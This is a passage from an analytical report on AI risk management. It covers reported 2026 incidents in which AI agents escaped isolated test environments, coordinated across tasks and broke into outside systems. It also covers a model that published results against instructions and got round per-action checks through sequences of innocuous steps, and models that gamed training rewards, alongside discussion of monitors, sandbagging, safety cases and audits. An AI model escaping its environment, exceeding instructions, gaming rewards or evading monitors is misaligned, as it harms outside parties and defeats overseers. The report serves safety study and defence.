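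After repeating its tests with the new model, the company can give the new agent a small share of the work, on test servers, and restart the count of new kinds of failure. It also needs to keep the old model ready, because managers will be reluctant to halt the new agent if that leaves them with no agent.

Anthropic applied a strict form of this to its own training. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results. According to Anthropic, its staff were producing new tasks faster than they could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded cheating. In April 2026 it froze all changes for about a month, during which it flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for faults. It rebuilt the system, wrote a specification for tasks and rewards, and required every repaired task to pass a new review before being used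 again.

In February, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was learning to get high scores from its scoring program without doing the work properly. It discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks. It could do this only because it had kept the earlier copy and noticed the signs quickly.

Reviewing changes one by one can miss security gaps. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI notes that these gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Each change might pass its own review. OpenAI therefore recommends that organisations keep testing whether their most important protections still hold by having AI agents try to break them.

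### What went wrong in 2026

AI developers disclosed more about their control failures in 2026 than in any earlier year. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that can work unattended for hours or days. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. It once published a result on a public website despite instructions to report only inside the company. Another time, it got round a check on its individual actions by taking a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

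OpenAI's tests hadn't captured this behaviour. Staff found it because the company had released the model to only a few people and was monitoring its use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity, so it restored limited access.

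This is a good example of step 9 and of the value of starting small. The rerun is limited evidence because it used failures that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, which is better evidence. But the safeguards covered only this model's internal use. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to a much more serious incident in its evaluations.

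#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents working on separate tasks found a way to exchange messages, got out through previously unknown flaws, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were mostly looking for answers to their test questions.

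Several warning signs preceded the break-in. In late May a team inside OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who later handled the security response. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alarm. The responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded and brought down the internal service they were misusing. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. A day later the agents found another way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm that led to the discovery until 19 July.

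Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Scoring the events as precursors might have helped. By late June the isolation had failed, and the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were not running on these tests, so little remained to keep the agents out of other people's computers. The events would therefore have scored high even though no outsider had reported harm. The July repair also dealt only with particular flaws, although the more important finding was that the agents could discover such flaws and tell each other about them.

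OpenAI had left out the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that refuses hacking requests, but a poor one to go without a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm, which wouldn't affect the score. OpenAI says its current monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be too favourable to the monitor, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve how well its monitoring recognises such behaviour.

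In response to the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

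#### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

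The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so they went unnoticed for up to three months. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had detected the intrusion. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records, after the tests were over. Such reviews can easily miss incidents this rare. If Anthropic had examined one run in 100 at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

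The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest carried on. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that three incidents can't show that newer models are safer.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and it later paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, state in the instructions what is out of bounds, and monitor each run as it happens.

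Anthropic's review in the spring found that configuration errors had caused some of its training runs to reward or penalise models for what they wrote in their reasoning. Developers avoid doing this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasons, and monitors read the reasoning to catch bad behaviour. A mistake of this kind can weaken a monitor even if nobody changes the monitor itself.

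#### Later disclosures and pauses

Other developers had similar trouble. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports a break-in by Meta's model in August, after a configuration error during testing gave it internet access. The testing firm, Irregular, was also Anthropic's partner. In September, Google disclosed that its model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

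In the autumn, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that four Anthropic models had reached outside systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had left internet access on. The newspaper says Anthropic hadn't disclosed these incidents before, but they closely resemble the July cases, so it would be unwise to count them as separate evidence. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft.

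Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of its next model's main training until at least January. This may partly be the same delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

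Unlike the summer pauses, which began after something had gone wrong, this one began before an incident forced it. Anthropic decided that its controls weren't good enough for the next model and delayed the model, which is how a company should use a leading indicator. But outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic has met its own standard unless they know what measure and what value would allow training to begin.

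### Known controls and unlisted failures

The incidents of 2026 are a first test of whether ICMM's second assumption, that most serious events come from applying known controls badly, holds for AI. Most of these incidents involved several controls, so sorting the control failures is more informative than sorting the incidents. The table covers the four cases that developers have described in enough detail.

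| Case | What failed | Group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | A persistent model got past the limits of its environment | Nobody had listed it |
| OpenAI's long-running model | A check on single actions missed a harmful sequence | Nobody had listed it (arguable) |
| Hugging Face incident | Existing monitors were not running on the tests | Known control not applied |
| Hugging Face incident | The isolation had flaws that nobody knew about | Nobody had listed it (arguable) |
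| Hugging Face incident | Agents on separate tasks worked together | Nobody had listed it |
| Hugging Face incident | Staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests | Known control failed in a listed way |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Nobody checked that the environment was sealed or watched the runs live | Known control not applied |
| Anthropic's training | A safeguard against scoring the model's reasoning failed through a configuration error | Known control failed in a listed way |

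By this count, four of the eight failures involve known controls that the developer didn't apply or that failed in a familiar way. The other four were unlisted, but two of them could easily count as listed. OpenAI's tests hadn't covered harmful sequences of harmless-looking steps, though researchers had written about them for years. Nobody knew of the particular flaws in OpenAI's isolation, but every security engineer expects software to have some unknown flaws. If "listed" means that somebody in the industry had described the general kind of failure, six of the eight were listed.

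The split therefore depends on how broadly the list describes failures and on whose list it is. ICMM's assumption is about what the industry knows, but a company can base its standards and tests only on its own list.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that both explanations can be true. Nobody had listed cooperation between the agents as a possible failure, but a familiar control, monitoring the tests as they ran, would probably have revealed it in time. This gives some support to ICMM's advice to concentrate on applying known controls well, even where its assumption about the causes is doubtful. The support is strongest for controls that don't depend on the cause, such as watching every run and stopping when nobody can explain an alert. A longer list of forbidden actions would have helped much less.

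Eight failures are too few to settle whether most failures are of known kinds. Even if they were a random sample, finding four of the eight to be of known kinds would be compatible with a true share from 16% to 84%, and finding six would be compatible with 35% to 97%. The eight also come from only two companies, and five occurred in tests of hacking skill where developers had switched off some safeguards, so ordinary use may produce a different mixture.

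How the cases were found could bias the count in either direction. Anthropic searched its records for unexpected internet access, so it was bound to find configuration errors and unlikely to find more unusual failures. A developer may also prefer to call a failure new, since an unknown flaw is less embarrassing than a connection left open by mistake. The public never learns the details of most events. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, reports that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September.

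American nuclear plants must report certain kinds of events to the regulator even if the events cause no harm, and the precursor programme draws on those reports. A comparable rule for AI developers would provide far more cases, and developers would no longer choose which ones to include.

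## The safety case and its independent check

The company now has test results, indicators, and a log of events that did no harm. None of these alone is enough for a manager to decide whether the agent may run. A safety case combines them into an argument that somebody else can check. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted it.

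### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the monitor misses at most 1% of out-of-scope actions of the listed kinds". Evidence is a record, such as the results of 299 tests with no misses. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the argument might be that the test actions resemble real ones, that the tested monitor is the version now in use, and that nobody adjusted it after seeing the results.

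Authors often leave out the argument linking evidence to a claim because it seems obvious to them. Feakins and colleagues found an example in a published AI safety case, where the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Readers have to work out for themselves why that evidence should be enough and whether it is relevant to attacks nobody has tried.

Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used method, the author puts the main claim at the top and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The diagram makes it easy to spot a claim with no support, but it doesn't reveal a claim that nobody thought of, just as a bowtie diagram doesn't reveal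 an unlisted cause.

### A short case for the coding agent

Suppose the company has installed its checkpoints and wants to show that its programmers can safely use the agent on the listed code repositories, with the current model. By "safely" it means that at most two out-of-scope actions a month succeed and that none does serious harm. Its safety case consists of four claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
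|---|---|---|
| 1. At most two out-of-scope actions a month succeed | The agent makes about 200 attempts a month and the monitor misses at most 1%, even if no other control helps | The log of attempts and 299 clean tests |
| 2. The monitor is switched on | A break anywhere between an action and its alert shows up within a day | Daily test actions from all 50 machines |
| 3. Failures that nobody has listed do limited harm | The checkpoints, the cap on exports and the backups work whatever the cause | Tests of the checkpoints and the cap, and a trial recovery from backup |
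| 4. The company will notice if the first three claims stop being true | Its indicators use records that the agent can't change | The nightly comparison of connections with tasks, and the monthly count of new kinds of failure |

The case also needs a statement of what the company assumes about failures it hasn't listed. Using the figures it has collected so far, the company could write:

> Our two teams found 50 failure modes, and the overlap between their lists suggests at least 10 more. About 6% of the out-of-scope attempts we recognise each month are of new kinds, and we expect the monitor to miss about 30% of those. We have no estimate for attempts that we can't recognise, and we rely on the checkpoints, the export cap and the backups against them. These figures no longer apply once we change the model.

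In the longer statement, the company gives numbers where it has some basis for them and admits where it has none, so a manager can decide whether to accept the gap. Many companies would be tempted to write instead that they have identified all significant failure modes, which sounds better but which no test could support.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim could be false, or why the evidence might not support it. An assessor can look for defeaters by completing the sentence "This would be false if…" for each claim. An assessor could find at least four defeaters in the company's case, even though it looks careful.

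The first comes from the company's own figures. Its withheld-category tests suggested that, once new kinds are included, the monitor misses about 2.7% of attempts, or between five and six a month. Claim 1 allows only two. The 299 tests covered the listed kinds, but the claim is about all out-of-scope actions, and nobody noticed the difference. The company could keep the claim by cutting the agent's work until it made only about 73 attempts a month. It could try to improve the monitor, which would have to catch 99% of attempts of the new kinds as well. It could claim some credit for the isolation and the checkpoints, once it had tested them jointly with the monitor. Or it could raise the figure in the claim to six and ask a manager to accept it.

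The second defeater concerns the evidence. The assessor compares version numbers and finds that the supplier updated the model inside the monitor eight days after the tests. The 299 results are accurate, but they come from a version of the monitor that the company no longer runs.

The third concerns unlisted failures. Claim 3 would be false if the agent damaged something valuable that the company hadn't thought to protect. The checkpoints guard the customer database and the edge of the network, and the export cap covers customer records. The assessor asks where the company keeps the finished software that its customers download. It is on an internal server with no checkpoint, so an agent could alter the software there and customers would install the altered version. The company's case relies on a list of valuable things instead of a list of causes. This list is shorter and easier to complete,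 but someone still has to check it.

For the fourth, the assessor reads 50 recent tasks and finds that in 20 of them a hurried programmer gave the agent's scope as "all systems". Any action the agent takes during those tasks counts as within scope, so the checkpoints allow it and the nightly comparison finds a matching task. This one habit undermines both claim 3 and claim 4, even though all the equipment works.

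The company can respond to a defeater by changing the system, narrowing the claim, or leaving the doubt in the case for a manager to accept. It should keep resolved defeaters on record because a new model could bring them back. If an assessor finds no defeaters, that result is as hard to interpret as a red team's report of no problems.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before.

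Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, reported on his investigation for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people who prepared the safety case generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. The case contained many errors and missed the most important dangers. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and a further 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

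The Ministry of Defence had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as the independent adviser that was supposed to catch such problems. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

Engineers could have foreseen the fire risk. The aircraft's drawings showed both the duct and the fuel system, and engineers have always known that leaking fuel and hot metal are dangerous together. The long record of safe flying made people less inclined to look for the risk. That record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because part of it came from before 1982, when engineers hurriedly added air-to-air refuelling during the Falklands War. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it cites an old model's good record in the safety case for a new one.

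Feakins and colleagues call this failure "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already think. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for risks. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, though a new name would probably have helped less than an adviser who read the reports.

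### The independent check offshore

British offshore law requires an independent check of the most important equipment on every oil and gas installation. Until the 1990s, an approved body issued each installation a certificate of fitness, which showed that it met prescribed rules when surveyors examined it. HSE's *Verification* explains that operators must now have a verification scheme and keep it under continual review. Under this scheme, an independent competent person gives assurance that the safety-critical elements are suitable and will remain so for the life of the installation. The scheme also covers specified equipment for preventing fires and explosions and for responding to emergencies.

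The "person" is usually an engineering inspection company. Under the 2015 regulations, people are not independent if any responsibility they have had for the thing being examined might compromise their objectivity. An independent person must also be sufficiently separate from the managers responsible for it. An operator's own employee can in principle qualify. The operator chooses and pays the independent person, which is a weakness because someone who hopes to keep a contract may be reluctant to write an unwelcome report.

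The operator first makes a record of the installation's safety-critical elements and invites the independent person to comment on it. The operator then either draws up the verification scheme, for which it must consult the independent person, or has that person draw it up. The scheme sets out how each element needs to be examined and tested, and how often. For example, the examiner might watch the crew test a firewater pump, or check the records of how quickly an emergency valve closes. The first examinations show whether an element is suitable, and later ones show whether it still is.

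The operator must record any reservation the independent person has about the record or the scheme, even if the operator disagrees. It must also record what the examiners found, what repairs they recommended and what action followed, and have a way of getting important findings to managers at the right level.

The regulator, not the independent person, has the power to shut down an installation. It also has to accept the operator's safety case before the installation can operate. Inspectors can check that the scheme exists, that people follow it and that managers act on its findings. If any of these checks fails, inspectors can order improvements, prohibit dangerous work or prosecute. A written reservation helps them because it shows that the operator knew about a problem.

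When a list is incomplete, the most useful part of the scheme is the invitation for the examiner to comment on the record before testing starts, because an examiner who only tests the items on a list will never find the missing one. The company could copy this by showing its assessor the list of critical controls and asking what should be on it. The assessor who asked about the download server was doing this. However, an examiner with the same training and experience as the operator's engineers may well miss the same things.

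### The dispute over safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers "should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough" to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since produced sketches and templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

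The best reason for this demand is that people can correct a written argument. When something goes wrong, they can see which claim was false and what else depended on it. A written argument might have helped with Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations. Anyone writing a safety case for those tests would have had to claim that the models had no internet access and find evidence for it. The only evidence would have been an understanding with the firm that ran the environment, so an assessor would probably have asked somebody to check the connection.

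#### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method behind it. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases argue only that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing dangerous. Engineers accept an aeroplane because of decisions made throughout its development, in which testing is one of many steps. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers don't adopt the method, they can't cite its success in other industries as a reason to use safety cases.

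A safety case that starts at deployment comes too late to influence decisions made during training that tests at the end can't undo. Developers decide, for example, whether to remove material about weapons from the training data and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A case that covered the model's whole life would still be of little help with design, because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour back to its training, whereas aircraft engineers know which design decision prevents which accident.

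But returning to the established method would not solve the problem of unlisted failures. Feakins and colleagues offer a sample case with the top-level claim that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by examining two hazards: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The sample is an illustration, so it can fairly leave out other known hazards. But its structure has no dedicated place for hazards that nobody has identified. It needs a separate claim about them, like the company's claim 3.

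#### The objection that the confidence is unjustified

Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five developers' safety policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their main complaint is that the policies make almost no allowance for threats that nobody yet understands. They argue that mature industries assume "we have probably missed something important" and plan for it. The three wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, but the views are their own.

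Collman and colleagues take their best example from Anthropic's policy of March 2025, in which Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. In the same policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left it out of the commitments because it was not well enough understood. They reply that poor understanding of a danger is no evidence that it is small. They would have accepted an argument that the risk was below some stated level.

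They want developers to publish a probability of catastrophe that includes unknown causes, even if part of it is a guess. That is more than some mature industries provide. The American nuclear regulator, for example, has no calculation for causes nobody has thought of. A guessed number for such causes could also mislead, because readers tend to forget that it was a guess. But a developer that has to write down a number must at least admit that the risk isn't zero, and others can then challenge the number. A reasonable compromise, which the company adopted, is to give figures where there is some data and say plainly where there is none.

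Collman and colleagues also point out that a capability test shows only the least that a model can do. A model may perform better when a user finds a better prompt, or may deliberately do badly on the test. Writing "the model can't do this" in a safety case when the evidence is only that "the model didn't do this in our tests" introduces a defeater that any assessor should find. The details of their review are out of date because it used policies from early 2025 and, for OpenAI, December 2023. Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

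#### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, in the week after an agent got past its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI proposed a stricter practice in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

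The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. Developers would check training tasks for ways to cheat, keep unalterable records of what agents do, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. A live monitor would alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers would also attack every service that a model could access during training, such as a store of saved web pages. This last guideline is directly relevant to unlisted failures because developers would search for routes out of the environment without first asking why a model would take them.

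The proposal partly addresses the concern raised by Feakins and colleagues, since it moves the safety case earlier, from release to training. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier stages of training or the use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a case by stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's reviews will have this problem unless someone also reads the cases together.

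The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks that carrying it out in full would put the company far ahead of current practice. That seems fair, but the larger weakness is who judges the result. OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board to review its decisions, and neither is independent in the offshore sense.

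According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection to safety cases. He thinks they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. The Nimrod shows that Greenblatt's worry is realistic, because its safety case reassured people who should have been looking for hazards. A stated argument is therefore better than none, as supporters claim, only if somebody outside the project seriously tries to defeat it, and without that challenge it can be worse.

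### How much an auditor can see

An outsider's ability to defeat a safety case depends on what the developer lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can justify. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see or do | When it might be possible, as judged in January 2026 |
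|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model from outside, with safety filters on or off, see its written reasoning, and read a small amount of internal information | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | See part of the inside of key systems, samples of training and test records, safety cases, records of decisions and past incidents, and interview staff | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
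| AAL-3, high | Several years | Have full access to all models and training data, monitor continuously, and examine any system, process or decision | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Use records that would reveal tampering, inspect sites at short notice, and bring in several independent teams | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the developer's word for what they can't test. They can find a dangerous ability that standard methods reveal, but not a mismatch between the developer's documents and what its staff do. An AAL-1 auditor of the coding agent would probably miss the 20 tasks with a scope of "all systems". An AAL-2 auditor might find them by reading a sample of tasks and interviewing programmers. Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also look for deliberate deception, but only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception.

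Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 auditors would check most or all of the developer's safety case, which is a large improvement, but they would start from the developer's list of dangers. They could also attack the system beyond the standard tests and look at past incidents, either of which could reveal a danger missing from that list. AAL-3 is the first level that would give auditors real freedom to search for unlisted failures, because they could follow a suspicion anywhere in the company.

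Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind a finding and withdraw the finding automatically when any of them stops being true. This is essential for AI because a finding could be out of date within days.

### Who has to let an auditor in

As of December 2026, a developer could volunteer for such an audit, but the main American laws and pledges did not yet require one.

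Illinois has gone furthest, with the first state law that makes large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It is aimed at the most advanced models, those that bring in more than $500 million a year, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the requirements for audits and a safety framework start only in 2028. In late November, FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed the Act as starting on 1 January.

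According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework has to cover the assessment of catastrophic risks, the measures against them, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations, and the developer's own use of its models. That summary doesn't mention a search for risks outside the list. The bill itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to deaths or injuries on a large scale. A developer could argue that a failure on nobody's list was not foreseeable. A court might answer that a failure is foreseeable if a reasonable search would have found it, which would give developers a strong reason to search. Until someone settles this, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer complied with a framework that missed the most important danger.

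California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or use staff who, within the past 12 months, were responsible at the audited company for what is being audited. These restrictions resemble the offshore rule on independence. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, called Independent Verification Organizations. If somebody sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it, so developers have some incentive to pay for one.

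Each AB 1405 report must describe the limits of the audit. This requirement is the closest any of these measures comes to the company's statement about unlisted failures, and a good auditor could use the description to say whether anyone looked for those failures.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House accord, a voluntary, non-binding pledge. CBS News reports that it calls for internal teams that monitor capabilities, independent external audits, and a board committee that oversees the reports from both. The reported terms don't include a search for unlisted failures.

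Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have supported the idea. As of late September, however, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation. Mondaq reports that California's governor ordered a state agency to advise him by 16 November on whether embedding Independent Verification Organizations at AI developers would work.

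Embedded evaluators are well placed to notice a failure that nobody has listed, because they see the odd events that never reach a report. In late May, for example, a team at OpenAI saw an agent get onto the internet without permission, but the warning was not passed on in time. An embedded evaluator might have heard about it and asked more questions. However, people who work alongside a team for a year may begin to share its assumptions. Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, as it would with the human auditor in Mylius's analysis.

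OpenAI supports the Illinois law and both California laws. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, because it could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. On 1 December OpenAI went further and proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but it did not say who would enforce this. InfoCom reports that in September OpenAI had said its proposed international standards were not a system for licensing or approving models. The offshore regulator has a power that these proposals leave out, since an operator can't start production until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

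As described by their sponsors and in lawyers' summaries, none of these measures expressly requires anyone to search for unlisted failures. The company can require such a search without waiting for a law. Its contract with the assessor can specify that the assessor will work without the company's list of failure modes for the first ten days and will report what they tried in that time.

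## Reporting the state of controls to management and the board

An assessor can find that the monitor's evidence is out of date, but can't halt the agent. Someone in the company with the authority to act on that finding has to receive it, along with the test results and indicators.

### An owner for every control

In step 6 of its process, ICMM asks a company to name an owner for each severe event, each critical control and each verification task. The owner is a position, such as mine manager, so the duty doesn't lapse when somebody leaves. ICMM suggests a reporting line from the person who does the checks up to the board.

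| Position | What it owns | What it reports or receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A verification task | Reports the results regularly to the line manager |
| Line manager | A critical control | Reports on the control's health every week |
| Mine manager | A severe event | Reviews monthly reports and passes them to the company's leaders |
| Chief operating officer and leadership team | | Combine the reports from all sites and discuss them every quarter |
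| Board | | Receives a report twice a year |

If each report just misses the next one, news of a failed control could take about ten months to reach the board. That delay is tolerable at a mine because the mine manager can act much sooner, but an AI developer might have replaced its model twice by then. The company with the coding agent should therefore report to its board every quarter and let each control's owner halt the agent without asking anyone.

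At East Coast Coal, most of the working group expected the safety department to do the checks. The senior manager who sponsored the project replied that line managers are responsible for checking that people do the work as intended, and the group agreed. This gives the job to the person best placed to repair the control, but that person also has a reason to report good news. ICMM therefore wants a separate review, perhaps every quarter, of whether the checks are thorough and whether control owners judge their controls accurately.

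The company can easily find owners for its isolation, its monitor and its stop procedure. But two of the defeaters its assessor found concerned the scopes that programmers give their tasks and the server from which customers download software, and nobody owned either. The owner of the event (here, any action outside the authorised scope) should therefore also own the list of failure modes and be responsible for finding what is missing from it. Otherwise every control owner can truthfully report that their control works while nobody is responsible for failures elsewhere. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in AI developers' public documents, which named nobody to pause or restrict a model.

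### How details get lost on the way up

In Step 8, ICMM says reports should show where performance differs from what the company expected. At the lowest level, people answer yes-or-no questions and add detail only when something is wrong. The control's owner then summarizes the answers as a single rating, often green, amber or red. For the event as a whole, ICMM suggests either averaging the controls' ratings or using the lowest one.

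In ICMM's worked example, a line manager at East Coast Coal reviews the records for the shearers' picks and rates the control red. One shearer is overdue for inspection, and maintenance on three others has been late for three weeks because of urgent repairs to the ventilation system. Rock samples also show that the layer above the coal still contains enough quartz to make sparks likely.

The manager's weekly report includes the two delays but omits the quartz. In the next report up, the mine manager, who owns the event, writes only "clear maintenance backlog" about the picks. The senior managers who read it can't tell that the ventilation, which keeps gas from building up, needed emergency repairs in the same weeks that worn picks were most likely to make sparks. Each fact matters more because of the others, but the senior managers see a routine maintenance job. An amber rating might not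 prompt them to ask questions the way a red one might.

The company could lose information in the same way by reporting a late review of the approved list and a late test of the monitor as two small delays. Together, the delays mean that nobody has recently checked either control that should stop a direct connection. A control owner should therefore mention problems with other controls on the same line of the bowtie, even if another department owns those controls.

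### Good injury figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up and paid for an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. Its eleven members included Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and found serious deficiencies in process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

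BP had considerably reduced the number of workers hurt in everyday accidents. In a statement reported by CBS News, the panel said BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety ...". The U.S. Department of Energy (2007), summarising the findings for its own sites, called the result a false sense of confidence. It added that BP did not hold its managers accountable for process safety and that workers lacked an open environment for raising concerns.

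The injury figures may well have been accurate, but they mostly measured other hazards. Handrails and safety boots reduce falls and foot injuries but don't stop a tank from overfilling. If the yearly chance of an explosion rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the injury rate would probably look the same until an explosion happened.

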